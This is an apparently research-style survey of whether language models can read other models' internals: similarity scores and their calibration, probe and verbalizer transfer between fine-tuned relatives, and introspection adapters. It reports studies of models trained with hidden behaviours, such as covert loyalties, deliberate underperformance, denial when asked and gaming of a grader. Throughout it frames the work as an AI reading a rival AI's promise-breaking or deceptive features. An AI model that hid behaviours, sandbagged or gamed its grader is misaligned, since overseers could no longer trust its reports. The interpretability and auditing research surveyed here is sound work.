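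Li (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, transformed both models at once instead of fitting one to the other. The method, which Li built for models with billions of weights, produced near-zero barriers between medium-sized language models.

But models can mix well without having the same features. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) attributes low barriers to the two models' computations running almost independently inside the merged network. If a wide network has room for both, a low barrier shows that the siblings don't interfere with each other, which is much less than one model needs to read the other's weights. That extra room might also be why Ainsworth and colleagues found that width helped. Descendants have a clear advantage on this measure. *Model Merging in the Era of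 Large Language Models* (2026) calls a shared pretrained starting point the most important factor behind strong connectivity.

An AI that had identified its own feature for planning to break a promise could fit a rotation within minutes and look for the same feature in a sibling. If the Pythia results are a guide, the rotated feature would have at best about a one in two chance of being active on roughly the right tokens, and a much lower chance in some layers. The AI would have to test the feature by running the sibling on situations that give the sibling a reason to break a promise. Larger siblings may match better or worse. McCann's largest models had about 70 million weights, and nobody has reported the same test on siblings with more than 10 billion.

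## What similarity scores show about readability

An AI that has another model's weights can run both models on the same inputs and score how similar their activations are. Most of the evidence that models converge on similar representations, including the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, consists of such scores. A high score suggests that what the AI knows about itself will also apply to the other model, but the score can also be high because of the models' width, the number of layers compared or the choice of inputs.

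### Two kinds of score

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of inputs. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average activation and then takes the inner product of the activations for inputs i and j. This produces a table K of pairwise similarities, and CKA is the cosine similarity between the two models' tables:

CKA = Σᵢⱼ Kᴬᵢⱼ Kᴮᵢⱼ / (‖Kᴬ‖ ‖Kᴮ‖)

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A score of 1 means that the two tables are proportional.

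The other kind is the mutual nearest-neighbour score that Huh and colleagues used, the average overlap between two models' lists of closest inputs. If Nᴬ(i) is model A's list of k neighbours for input i, then for n inputs the score is

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nᴬ(i) ∩ Nᴮ(i)| / k

Rotating a model's activations changes neither score, so two siblings that differed only by a rotation would get 1 on both.

The scores can disagree sharply. Suppose two tiny models represent each word with a single number:

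| | cat | dog | car | bus | red | blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with k = 1 the neighbour score is 1. CKA is only 0.25, because animals are closer to vehicles in one model and to colours in the other. (With one number per word, CKA is the squared correlation.) The opposite can happen with larger groups. If each group had 50 words, shuffling the words within each group in model B would barely change CKA but would give most words new neighbours.

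### Scores that rise when models share nothing

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed that CKA rises with the width of the models (the number of activations per layer), even when the activations are unrelated random numbers. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular, so each input is similar to itself and to almost nothing else. Both models' similarity tables therefore look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones everywhere else.

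Unrelated activations can get a high CKA score by chance if they are wide relative to the number of inputs. Comparing d coordinates in one model with d in another over n inputs produces d² accidental correlations, and each contributes about 1/(n − 1) when squared. If the activations vary equally in all directions, the average score is roughly d/(n + d), which is close to d/n when d is much smaller than n and approaches 1 when d is much larger. With 1,024 inputs and a width of 4,096, two unrelated models would score about 0.8.

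The chance level of the neighbour score is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs, whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found a highest score of 0.16 between language and vision models, which is low in absolute terms but about 16 times the chance level.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers often don't know which layers correspond, so they compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 layer pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Gröger and colleagues proved that the expected maximum can exceed the average by up to an amount proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of layer pairs. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper, and both can raise their raw scores.

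### What remains after calibration

To correct for this, the researchers shuffled one model's inputs, so that a photo of a beach might be paired with a caption about a cathedral. They then repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. A few hundred shuffles show what scores chance alone produces. If only 5% of them exceed a threshold τ, the calibrated score for an observed score s is

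s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model. They then measured how strongly each score was correlated with the language model's capability:

| Score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
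| Debiased CKA, which leaves out each input's similarity to itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Fit of the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The trend for more capable models to be more alike largely disappeared from the global scores but remained in the neighbour score. All 204 pairs were still more alike than chance on both CKA and the neighbour score, so the models do share some global structure.

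The Aristotelian hypothesis, named after Aristotle's work on relations, is a proposed replacement for the Platonic one. It holds that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. Even locally, the models matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Scores on a version of CKA that is sensitive only to very short distances fell to about zero after calibration.

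If two models' representations match only in which items are close neighbours, no single rotation will align them well, because a rotation preserves every distance. An AI reading a rival model might correctly infer that the rival groups threats with ultimatums and deadlines, yet be unable to use the position of its own group to find the rival's.

### Is the agreement only local?

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that comparing CKA with the neighbour score changes two things at once. CKA is global and depends on distances, while the neighbour score is local and does not. To separate the two, they built a global score that does not depend on distances. They connected all the inputs in each model with the shortest possible network of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that both trees contained.

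On the same kinds of models, this score also rose with capability after calibration. The researchers then gave less weight to a shared link when its length differed between the two models. At the loosest setting, the scores kept about 85% of their value, which suggests that the lengths typically differed by roughly 15 to 20%. At a setting where a 10% difference in length removes almost all of a link's weight, the scores kept less than 6% of their value, and the trend with capability flattened. The researchers conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

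Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the tree score is global. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links made up about 88% of the links the models shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining shared links were more common than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues found no reliable trend with model size.

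They also argue that the calibration may have removed the trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's activations effectively use, so it differs between layers. When researchers calibrate the maximum over all layer pairs, the pair with the highest chance level sets the threshold, and that may not be the pair where the models match best.

Suppose a small model's best match is 0.5 and its threshold is 0.2, which gives a calibrated score of 0.38. A larger model's best match is 0.6, but one of its other layers raises the threshold to 0.45, so its calibrated score is 0.27. Similarity then seems to fall with size, although the best match improved and the chance level at the matching layers may not have changed.

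Calibration weakened or reversed the correlation between CKA and model size in three of the four families of language models that Shi and colleagues tested. The correlation went from 0.68 to −0.85 in LLaMA-1, fell from 0.88 to 0.18 in OpenLLaMA, and nearly vanished in BLOOMZ. It stayed at about 0.9 in Pythia, where the raw scores grew faster than the threshold. When the researchers fixed the layers in advance and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any family.

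This reply reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families contributed only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. In LLaMA-1, calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the trend, which the researchers had not expected. The trends also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values. When Shi and colleagues skipped that step at the middle layers of BLOOMZ, larger models became less similar to the vision models on both CKA and the neighbour score.

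The papers also disagree about debiased CKA. Its trend disappeared when Gröger and colleagues calibrated it, but barely changed in the tests by Shi and colleagues. One possible reason is that Gröger's group ranked all the language models together by capability, while Shi's group looked at size within each model family.

Most of the difference between two models' distances is specific to particular pairs of inputs. Shi and colleagues tested whether the difference was instead a consistent stretch, with long distances in one model always a bit longer in the other, which a reader could easily undo. They fitted a curve from one model's distances to the other's, and it explained only about 0.1% more of the disagreement than a straight line did.

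### How the number of inputs changes the neighbour score

A weakness of the neighbour score is that it depends on the number of inputs. With more inputs, each input's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it, so the score measures agreement about finer distinctions. Two models that score high on a small set of inputs may therefore score lower on a larger one.

When Shi and colleagues increased the number of images from 256 to 16,384 and kept k at 10, the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. The score hardly changed for four pairs of Pythia-410M siblings. The siblings therefore agree about fine distinctions as well as coarse ones, as the kinship view predicts. But Shi and colleagues did not run the same test on unrelated language models, so the stability could come from both models in each pair being trained on text.

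Keeping k in proportion to the number of inputs made the scores much more stable. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes another measure, Information Imbalance, which is based on how highly the inputs closest to each other in one model rank among all the distances in the other. The result is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for unrelated models.

### Models that have learned nothing

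Shuffling the inputs shows whether two models are more alike than chance, but not whether they became alike through learning. Comparing trained models with untrained ones, whose weights are still random, can test that. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang made this comparison for 14 of their language models, using the same 800 reasoning problems as in their main tests. The untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for the trained models.

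Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between models comes from the transformer architecture, and that training makes models less similar. If so, high scores between two trained transformers would partly reflect their shared design. That part of the similarity wouldn't help one model read the other's weights, because an untrained network has no features that represent promises or threats.

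The width effect could explain much of the CKA result, though. Two of the 14 models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, have widths of 2,304 and 3,584. With 800 inputs, unrelated random activations of those widths would score about 0.78 if they varied equally in all directions. Trained models may score lower partly because their activations use fewer directions, which lowers the chance level. When Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated, untrained random networks, raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero.

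Width cannot explain the neighbour scores, however, which were also higher for the untrained models (0.592, against 0.435 for the trained ones). With five neighbours and 800 problems, chance would give about 0.006, so the untrained models did tend to place the same problems close together.

The models may have agreed because they were given the same text. Two problems that share many words, or have similar lengths, could end up close together in almost any network, trained or not. This is a guess, but the similarity may come from the inputs as much as from the architecture. All 14 models are transformers, so the experiment can't separate the two. Shuffling the inputs would not isolate this kind of similarity either, because it destroys everything the models have in common, learned or not.

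It is also unclear whether training makes models less alike overall. In the middle layers, the trained models' CKA reached 0.944, higher than the untrained average. The scores fall sharply after a model's answer is determined, so the result depends on which layers one compares.

Another small study shows how the choice of score affects conclusions about architecture. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared three models that read text only from left to right with the encoder of FLAN-T5, which reads in both directions. On CKA, the three were more like one another than like FLAN-T5, and architecture predicted similarity better than the training organisation or data source did. The neighbour score did not separate FLAN-T5 from the other three.

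### What a reader can infer from a high score

If CKA is exactly 1, a rotation and a change of scale will turn one model's activations into the other's on the inputs tested. A high score below 1 makes a good translation map more likely but doesn't guarantee one. A perfect neighbour score is weaker evidence, because one model's space could be a complicated bending or stretching of the other's and still give every input the same nearest neighbours.

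A low CKA doesn't rule out a translation map. Suppose two models' activations match in 100 coordinates of equal variance, except that one coordinate is ten times larger in the second model. CKA is only about 0.2, although dividing that coordinate by ten would make the activations identical.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, provide some direct evidence that high similarity scores accompany working maps between models. For each word, they found the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. They compared these directions across 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the average debiased CKA between models from different families was 0.78, compared with 0.002 when they shuffled the words. They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and used it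 to map the directions for 300 other words between models. Steering with the rotated directions was 92% as effective as steering with directions from the best linear map. So unrelated language models can share enough global structure for a simple map to work, at least for directions tied to single words.

A high score is much weaker evidence that two models use the same mechanisms. The models that Usama and Chang studied averaged a CKA of 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers and 0.906 where they gave the same answer. Mathematics may be a partial exception, because the models were more alike on easy math problems than on hard ones, the reverse of the overall pattern. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways.

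Similarity scores are also averages, so they can miss the features that a suspicious reader would most want to find. A feature that is active on one input in a thousand hardly affects the score, and a dormant backdoor doesn't affect it at all. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) points out that CKA does not identify which features two models share.

Goals are even harder to infer, because the scores compare activations at particular layers, not what later layers do with them. Two negotiating AIs could have identical activations up to layer 30, including a feature for "the other side can't check this promise", while their later layers use that feature to make lying more likely in one AI and less likely in the other. Both scores would still be 1 at layer 30. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren make the related philosophical point that what an internal state represents depends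 partly on how the rest of the system uses it, so researchers need to study its role in particular tasks.

An AI with both sets of weights can test readability directly instead of relying on a similarity score. With little more computing power, it can fit a map between the two models' features and check whether the translated features predict and steer the rival's behaviour on new inputs. Scores are more useful earlier, when the AI is choosing which layers to match or which open model to study as a stand-in for the rival.

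## How well interpretability tools carry over between models fine-tuned from the same base

An AI may not need to fit a map between its own activations and another model's if both were fine-tuned from the same base. Fine-tuning starts from the base's trained weights and usually changes them only slightly, so the residual stream coordinates and attention heads mostly keep their roles. A probe built for one fine-tuned model therefore has a good chance of working on another.

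The reader can also study just ΔW, the change that fine-tuning made to the base's weights. Many developers keep this change simple with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the base and trains two thin matrices whose product is ΔW. A full change to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix involves about 17 million numbers, while the smallest LoRA change involves 8,192. Much of the evidence on fine-tuned models comes from LoRA models, which are probably among the easiest to read.

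### Attention heads that keep their roles

In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested whether attention heads do the same job in a base model and its descendants. One family consisted of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, and two LLaVA models that other developers had trained from it to answer questions about images. Another consisted of Qwen2.5-7B and two multimodal descendants.

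The researchers gave each model some context, a question and an answer that was either true or made up. They recorded the output of every attention head at the last token of the answer and trained a separate probe on each head to tell true answers from made-up ones. A head's Truth Score is its probe's accuracy on held-out examples, averaged over five splits of the data. Vicuna has 32 layers of 32 heads, so it has 1,024 scores. The researchers correlated these with another model's scores, matching heads by position.

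When the researchers scored the base model and its descendant on comparable data, the correlations ranged from about 0.77 to 0.98. The correlations between Vicuna and its LLaVA descendants fell to between 0.51 and 0.64 when the researchers scored Vicuna on text and the descendants on a different dataset that included images. The correlations between Vicuna and Mistral-7B, an unrelated model, were only 0.04 to 0.08.

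The weights show the same contrast. The average distance between corresponding attention weights was about 0.03 within the Vicuna family and 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral. Choi and colleagues also report that fine-tuning changed the early layers most, and that 16 of LLaVA-1.5's 20 best heads were in layers 10 to 31. But those layers contain 69% of all the heads, so this is weak evidence that the best heads survive fine-tuning because they are in later layers.

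Neither contrast shows that Mistral lacks such heads. Heads within a layer have no natural order, so even a copy of Vicuna with its heads reordered would look distant on both measures. The scores may also not belong to individual heads. Choi and colleagues describe taking the outputs after the matrix that mixes the heads together and then cutting the result into equal pieces, which would make each score belong to a slice of the attention block's output. That would still help anyone reading models fine-tuned from the same base, because the coordinates themselves would keep their meaning.

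The researchers used a Procrustes test to check whether the unrelated models differ only in coordinates. They found the rotation that best mapped Vicuna's 1,024 probe directions onto Mistral's, then used the rotated probes on Mistral. The correlation between the resulting scores and Mistral's own rose from 0.10 to 0.31, and the rank correlation from 0.05 to 0.31. They conclude that the two models partly share these truthfulness signals but express them in different coordinates.

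Some of that rise could come from fitting the rotation to Mistral's own probes. Even for two sets of random directions, the best rotation brings the pairs to an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.85√(d/n), where d is the length of each direction and n is the number of pairs. With d = 128 and n = 1,024, that is 0.30. Fitting the rotation on half of the heads and testing it on the rest would show how much of the rise isn't due to fitting, but Choi and colleagues don't report such a check. They also didn't test any pair of models fine-tuned from the same base, so the experiment can't separate the effect of shared weights from that of shared architecture and data.

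The inherited scores have some practical use. When Choi and colleagues used Vicuna's scores to choose which heads to amplify in LLaVA-1.5, the share of objects it mentioned that weren't in the picture fell from 7.0% to 5.4%. With LLaVA's own scores, it fell to 6.2%. The same treatment made one of the Qwen descendants slightly worse. On a text benchmark, using Llama 2's scores raised the accuracy of its descendant Vicuna from 39% to 48%, still no better than guessing, which would get about 50%.

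### Using the base model's verbalizer on its descendants

A verbalizer is a harder test of transfer than a probe, because it has to describe something that fine-tuning added and that was not in the verbalizer's training.

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) took existing verbalizers for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and applied them, with no further training, to fine-tuned copies of those models. Each model had three copies, fine-tuned with LoRA to play Taboo with moon, ship or snow as the secret word. The verbalizers' descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions, depending on the base model.

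Torrielli and colleagues could rule out the possibility that the verbalizer was only reconstructing nearby text, because the three copies of each base read exactly the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. Activations contain a lot of information about the words a model has just read, so a verbalizer that recovers those words can sound insightful without revealing anything else about the model. But it would describe all three copies alike. Over the shared text, the verbalizer named the copy's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at 2.8% at most.

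In one example, three copies of a Gemma model had read the same part of a question asking for the secret word. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a celestial body for the first copy, the opposite of a boat for the second, and snow and ice for the third. The difference must come from the weights. The secret word was also readable before the copies had written anything. For the Llama copies, it appeared in the descriptions for 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% of positions in the reply.

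This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can carry over to lightly changed descendants, but a secret word is easy to detect. The fine-tuning made one concept relevant to nearly everything the model did, so the concept was active even while the model read a question. A tendency to break promises might be undetectable until a promise comes up.

### Subtracting the base model's activations

A reader that has the base can also run both models on the same text and describe only the difference:

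Δh(x) = h_rival(x) − h_base(x)

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this on 20 secret-word copies of each of the same four models. The verbalizers were trained only on ordinary activations, yet they recovered the word for most copies. They did best at the opening tokens, which set up the chat before the user's message. An activation depends only on the current token and earlier ones, so the user's message cannot affect these activations. A reader could therefore learn the secret without finding a good question or having the copy generate any text.

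The method produces some false leads. The verbalizers included "book" in their descriptions of almost every copy, whatever its secret was. Someone who had examined only the copy whose secret was "book" would have overestimated the method's accuracy. The researchers recommend comparing a description with those of other fine-tuned models before believing it.

Broader changes were harder to identify. The researchers also examined three models that others had trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Such training can make a model misbehave more generally. An AI agent used each tool's output to work out what the fine-tuning had done, and a grader scored its answer from 1 to 5. The verbalizers averaged 2.67. Verbalizers of the kind that Karvonen and colleagues built averaged 3.18, and the Activation Difference Lens, which works partly by steering a model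 with the difference, averaged 3.55. An agent that could only ask the two models a few questions averaged 1.80.

The verbalizers lost points partly because their training led them to usually open descriptions with a label for the type of document, such as a blog-style article, which the agent mistook for the main finding. Further training on activation differences raised the rate at which they named the secret word on copies they had not seen, from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B.

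### Making a model describe its own weight change

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, set themselves a more ambitious task, which was to answer any question about how a fine-tuned model differs from its base. They created thousands of fine-tuned models whose changes they already knew. They then trained one LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these models, made the model describe its own change. If model i has the weight change ΔWᵢ and the correct description yᵢ, the training finds the adapter A that minimises

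−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | question; W_base + ΔWᵢ + A)

Every term contains the same base weights, W_base. The adapter consists of numbers added to particular weights, so there is no reason for it to work on a model with a different base. For models fine-tuned from the same base, though, it has to be trained only once.

In the main test, each model had a hidden topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when the user's message began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 models and tested it on another 100 by asking each what topic it had been trained on. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Qwen3-4B models' answers scored 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. The adapter did about as well as a questioner who already knew the code and could ask 20 questions.

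It failed in other ways:

- An adapter trained on hidden topics scored only 1.25 when Goel and colleagues used it on models that had learned a news story, and an adapter trained on news stories did no better on hidden topics.
- When they trained an adapter to report the secret code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 codes right for any of the five base models.
- Adapters trained on the simplest LoRA changes coped well with more complex ones, but did noticeably worse on Qwen3-4B when the fine-tuning had changed all the weights freely.

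Goel and colleagues suspect that codes are harder to find because the model has to invert whatever mechanism detects them, whereas to name the topic it only needs to set off the hidden behaviour in some form. If that is right, a reader might learn that a rival sometimes breaks promises without learning what makes it do so.

The adapter changes the model and lets it answer, without receiving the weight differences as numerical input. The researchers leave open whether the method mainly interprets the weights or the activations. Because the model is describing itself, the method's success also doesn't show that another model fine-tuned from the same base could give the same description.

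In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) got much better generalisation with larger models and more varied training examples. They also added a stage that rewarded accurate reports over invented ones. Their main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a covert political loyalty, all trained to deny them when asked. An AI investigator with ten guesses per model succeeded 59% of the time using the adapter, compared with 53% using the next best tool and 44% using the best tool that looks at a model's internals.

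The adapter could often reveal what a model did, but was less able to reveal when or why. Shenoy and colleagues used it on nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher. It revealed at least once that the model would obey harmful requests in seven of the nine cases, but it never revealed the cipher. Another model had learned dozens of odd habits that all served a hidden aim of getting high marks from the system that scored its answers. This model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and two without it, but never reported the aim.

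False alarms were also common. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33% of responses from two models that underperformed on purpose, and in 16% of responses from models that did not.

Shenoy and colleagues also planted a behaviour in the base before training the adapter. The adapter then reported it only 8% to 10% of the time, compared with 22% to 26% when they added the behaviour afterwards. An adapter like this is better at detecting how a fine-tuned model differs from its base than what the two share. If two rival models inherited the same unwanted behaviour, comparing either with the base would miss it, because subtracting the base removes it.

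### Changes that nobody planted

In all these tests, researchers had trained the model to have the behaviour the tool was meant to find. Real fine-tuning also has side effects. A company might train a model on customer service chats and find that it now refuses fewer harmful requests.

Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, collected 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published for their own purposes. They gave each model and its base 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks and scored how far each answer complied with a harmful request. They used the change in score to determine whether fine-tuning had made a model safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or hacking. They then trained adapters to make the models report these changes.

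They also changed the adapter's design. A standard adapter receives only a layer's input x and adds its output to the rest of the layer's output. Theirs receives the base's contribution W_base x and the fine-tuning's contribution ΔW x separately, so it can compare them. The reports carried over to new fine-tuned models and new safety categories, and the new design performed better on average than the standard one.

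Yoshida and colleagues built this adapter for models whose fine-tuning sits in a separate module, as with LoRA. A reader that has the full weights of both a rival and the base could get the same two inputs by subtracting the base's weights from the rival's, though the adapter might do worse on changes that aren't low-rank. The study is closer to the situation of rival AIs than the studies with planted secrets are, but it measures only whether a model complies with harmful requests. A model can become more willing to deceive a negotiating partner without changing on that measure.

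### How much further training is too much?

The paper on activation differences has the most direct evidence on when a tool stops working. Its researchers passed activations from fine-tuned models through the base's verbalizer, rebuilt them from the descriptions, and measured how much of the variance survived. They also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. On this scale, 0 means no movement and 1 means about as much as the typical spread between ordinary prompts in the base model. The results for the secret-word copies were:

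| Base model | Shift, ordinary prompts | Shift, secret-word prompts | Change in variance explained, ordinary prompts | Change in variance explained, secret-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Only Llama's verbalizer got much worse, and because it had started as the best of the four, it still rebuilt activations about as well as Qwen's. Torrielli and colleagues still recovered secret words from fine-tuned copies of Llama, though less often than from the other models' copies. Llama's activations moved furthest, but its verbalizer also lost more accuracy for the same amount of movement, so neither movement nor model size alone explains the decline.

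Much heavier training made the verbalizer unusable. It was built for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, which comes from the same pretrained base but which its developers trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code. This is a single case, and neither model was trained from the other, as each had its own instruction tuning after they split. It does show that a shared base alone doesn't keep a tool working. Zhu and colleagues could still recognise Llemma as a descendant of Llama 2 after very long further training, so an AI reading a rival's weights might be able to prove that the two share a base and still find that its old tools fail.

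None of these studies tested a model that had been through long reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a reward. This is a serious gap because developers use such training to turn language models into capable agents. We can't assume that the results from light fine-tuning hold for models trained this way. The same is true of the results from Qwen2.5-Coder, because predicting trillions of tokens of code may change a network quite differently from practising negotiation.

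The table suggests that problems would start on prompts related to the fine-tuning, where activations moved roughly three to five times as far as on ordinary ones. If a rival had spent months learning to negotiate, a reader that checked its verbalizer on everyday text might conclude that the tool still worked, then get poor descriptions of the negotiations it cared about. It should measure the shift on negotiation prompts instead, which only requires running the two models on the same text. A large shift is a reason for concern but doesn't prove that the tool has failed, since Gemma-3-27B's activations moved a long way with little loss.

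If a tool fails on a heavily trained descendant of the base model, the reader could fit a map from the descendant's activations back to the base's, or train the verbalizer further on the descendant. Nobody tried either on Qwen2.5-Coder, so it is unclear how much work a shared base would still save the reader.

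## Whether a model explains itself and its relatives better than unrelated models

A verbalizer built for one model can work on its descendants, but an unrelated model might have worked just as well. Testing this requires training several models to explain the same target and comparing the results. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* to test the privileged access hypothesis. Their explainers included close relatives of the target, so the results also show how much being related helps.

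### How the explainers learned

The target in the main experiment was Llama-3.1-8B. Li and colleagues took feature directions from SAEs that another team had trained on the model's residual stream, with about 131,000 features for each layer. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a short machine-written description of each feature, such as "city names".

The explainer is a second language model trained to write these descriptions. A language model first turns each token into a vector, called an embedding. The researchers wrote questions with a gap, such as "What does ___ mean at layer 12?", and put the feature's direction v in the gap as if it were an embedding. They trained the explainer to answer with the Neuronpedia description, without giving it the texts that activate the feature.

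An explainer can't take in v directly if its own residual stream has a different width. The target's stream has 4,096 numbers per token, and that of Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192. In such cases a matrix Π_ℓ, called a projection, converts vectors from layer ℓ of the target to the right length. The explainer and the projection train together to minimise

−log p(E | Π_ℓ v, ℓ)

where E is the correct description. The researchers tried two starting points for the 70B model's projection. One was random numbers. The other was a matrix they had already fitted to turn the target's activations into the 70B model's activations on the same text, which is a simple translation map.

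They tested the explainers on three kinds of vectors: SAE features left out of training, full activations from ordinary web text, and differences between the activations for two sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". For SAE features, a language model judged how well each answer matched the Neuronpedia description. Full activations and differences have no such description, so a "simulator" model used the explainer's answer to predict how strongly the vector would be present at each token of a text. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values, multiplied by 100.

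### Relatives did about as well as the model itself

| Explainer | Relation to Llama-3.1-8B | New SAE features (judge) | Full activations (simulator) | Differences (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Previous version | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Fine-tuned from it | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unrelated | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
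| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | Similar training, larger | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | Similar training, larger | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

The two close relatives explained the target almost as well as it explained itself, and both did far better on full activations than Qwen3-8B or the much larger Llama model. A smaller test with Gemma-2-9B as the target gave a similar result. Gemma scored 43.5 on its own SAE features and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5, but Gemma's instruction-tuned version scored highest, at 57.1. Li and colleagues think the tuned version's better grasp of instructions outweighed the slight mismatch between its activations and the target's.

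Llama-3-8B almost certainly shares trained weights with the target, Llama-3.1-8B, rather than being a separately trained sibling. Li and colleagues say that the two have the same architecture and very similar training, and that Llama-3.1-8B had further pretraining on longer and more multilingual text. That description doesn't settle whether the newer model started from the older one's weights. However, the two models' activations on the same text were 96.6% similar without any rotation, compared with 85.3% for the Instruct version and 0.1% for Qwen3-8B. Separately trained siblings normally use very different coordinates. The experiment therefore shows that descendants explain each other well, but it included no siblings.

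The unrelated models did much better on SAE features than on full activations. Qwen3-8B was six points behind the target on SAE features but 29 points behind on full activations. One likely reason is that all the explainers trained only on SAE features, about four million of them. A new feature often resembles one from training, and copying the description of the most similar training feature scored 58.5. A full activation is a sum of many features, and no explainer had seen one in training. The related models could apparently treat it much like an activation of their own.

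Training on SAE features prepared the unrelated models poorly for full activations. On these, they did worse than both the copying method (38.9) and an untrained copy of the target (43.3), although the untrained copy's score used the best of five attempts.

The comparison put the unrelated models at a disadvantage, though. Qwen3-8B has the same width as the target, but it received the vectors through a randomly initialized projection, and the researchers didn't try a pre-trained one. The 70B model's projection also started from random numbers, and because the researchers trained the model with LoRA, the projection could change only through low-rank updates. Starting from a pre-trained projection nearly tripled the 70B model's score on full activations. Much of the gap therefore comes from poor alignment between the models, and a better projection might close more of it.

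### How much training data a model saves by explaining itself

Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on smaller sets of features. With 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 89% of its final score on full activations (about 44 points), while Qwen reached 46% of its final score (about 10 points). Llama's score with 0.8% of the features was about twice Qwen's score with all of them.

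More data closed most of the gap between Llama and Qwen on SAE features. Llama scored about 54 and Qwen about 25 with the small set, but they scored 76.2 and 70.3 with the full set. An unrelated model could therefore make up most of its disadvantage on this task with more descriptions, though a language model has to produce each one. More SAE features did not close the gap on full activations.

The researchers didn't repeat this test with Llama-3-8B or the Instruct version. Both did about as well as the target with the full set, so they would probably save a similar amount of data.

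### Predicting what would change an answer

In two further tasks, the explainer had to predict the result of an experiment on the target. The first used activation patching, as Wang and colleagues did in Mamba. For example, the researchers ran Qwen3-8B on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced its activations at one token, over a block of layers, with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer received the text, the location of the change and the inserted vector, and had to say whether the target's answer would change, and to what.

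Qwen3-8B was exactly right about itself 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right about Qwen 54.1% of the time. On Llama, Llama itself scored 48.6% and Qwen scored 41.7%. But Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself when the researchers trained it without the inserted vector, so most of its advantage over Llama didn't depend on reading that vector.

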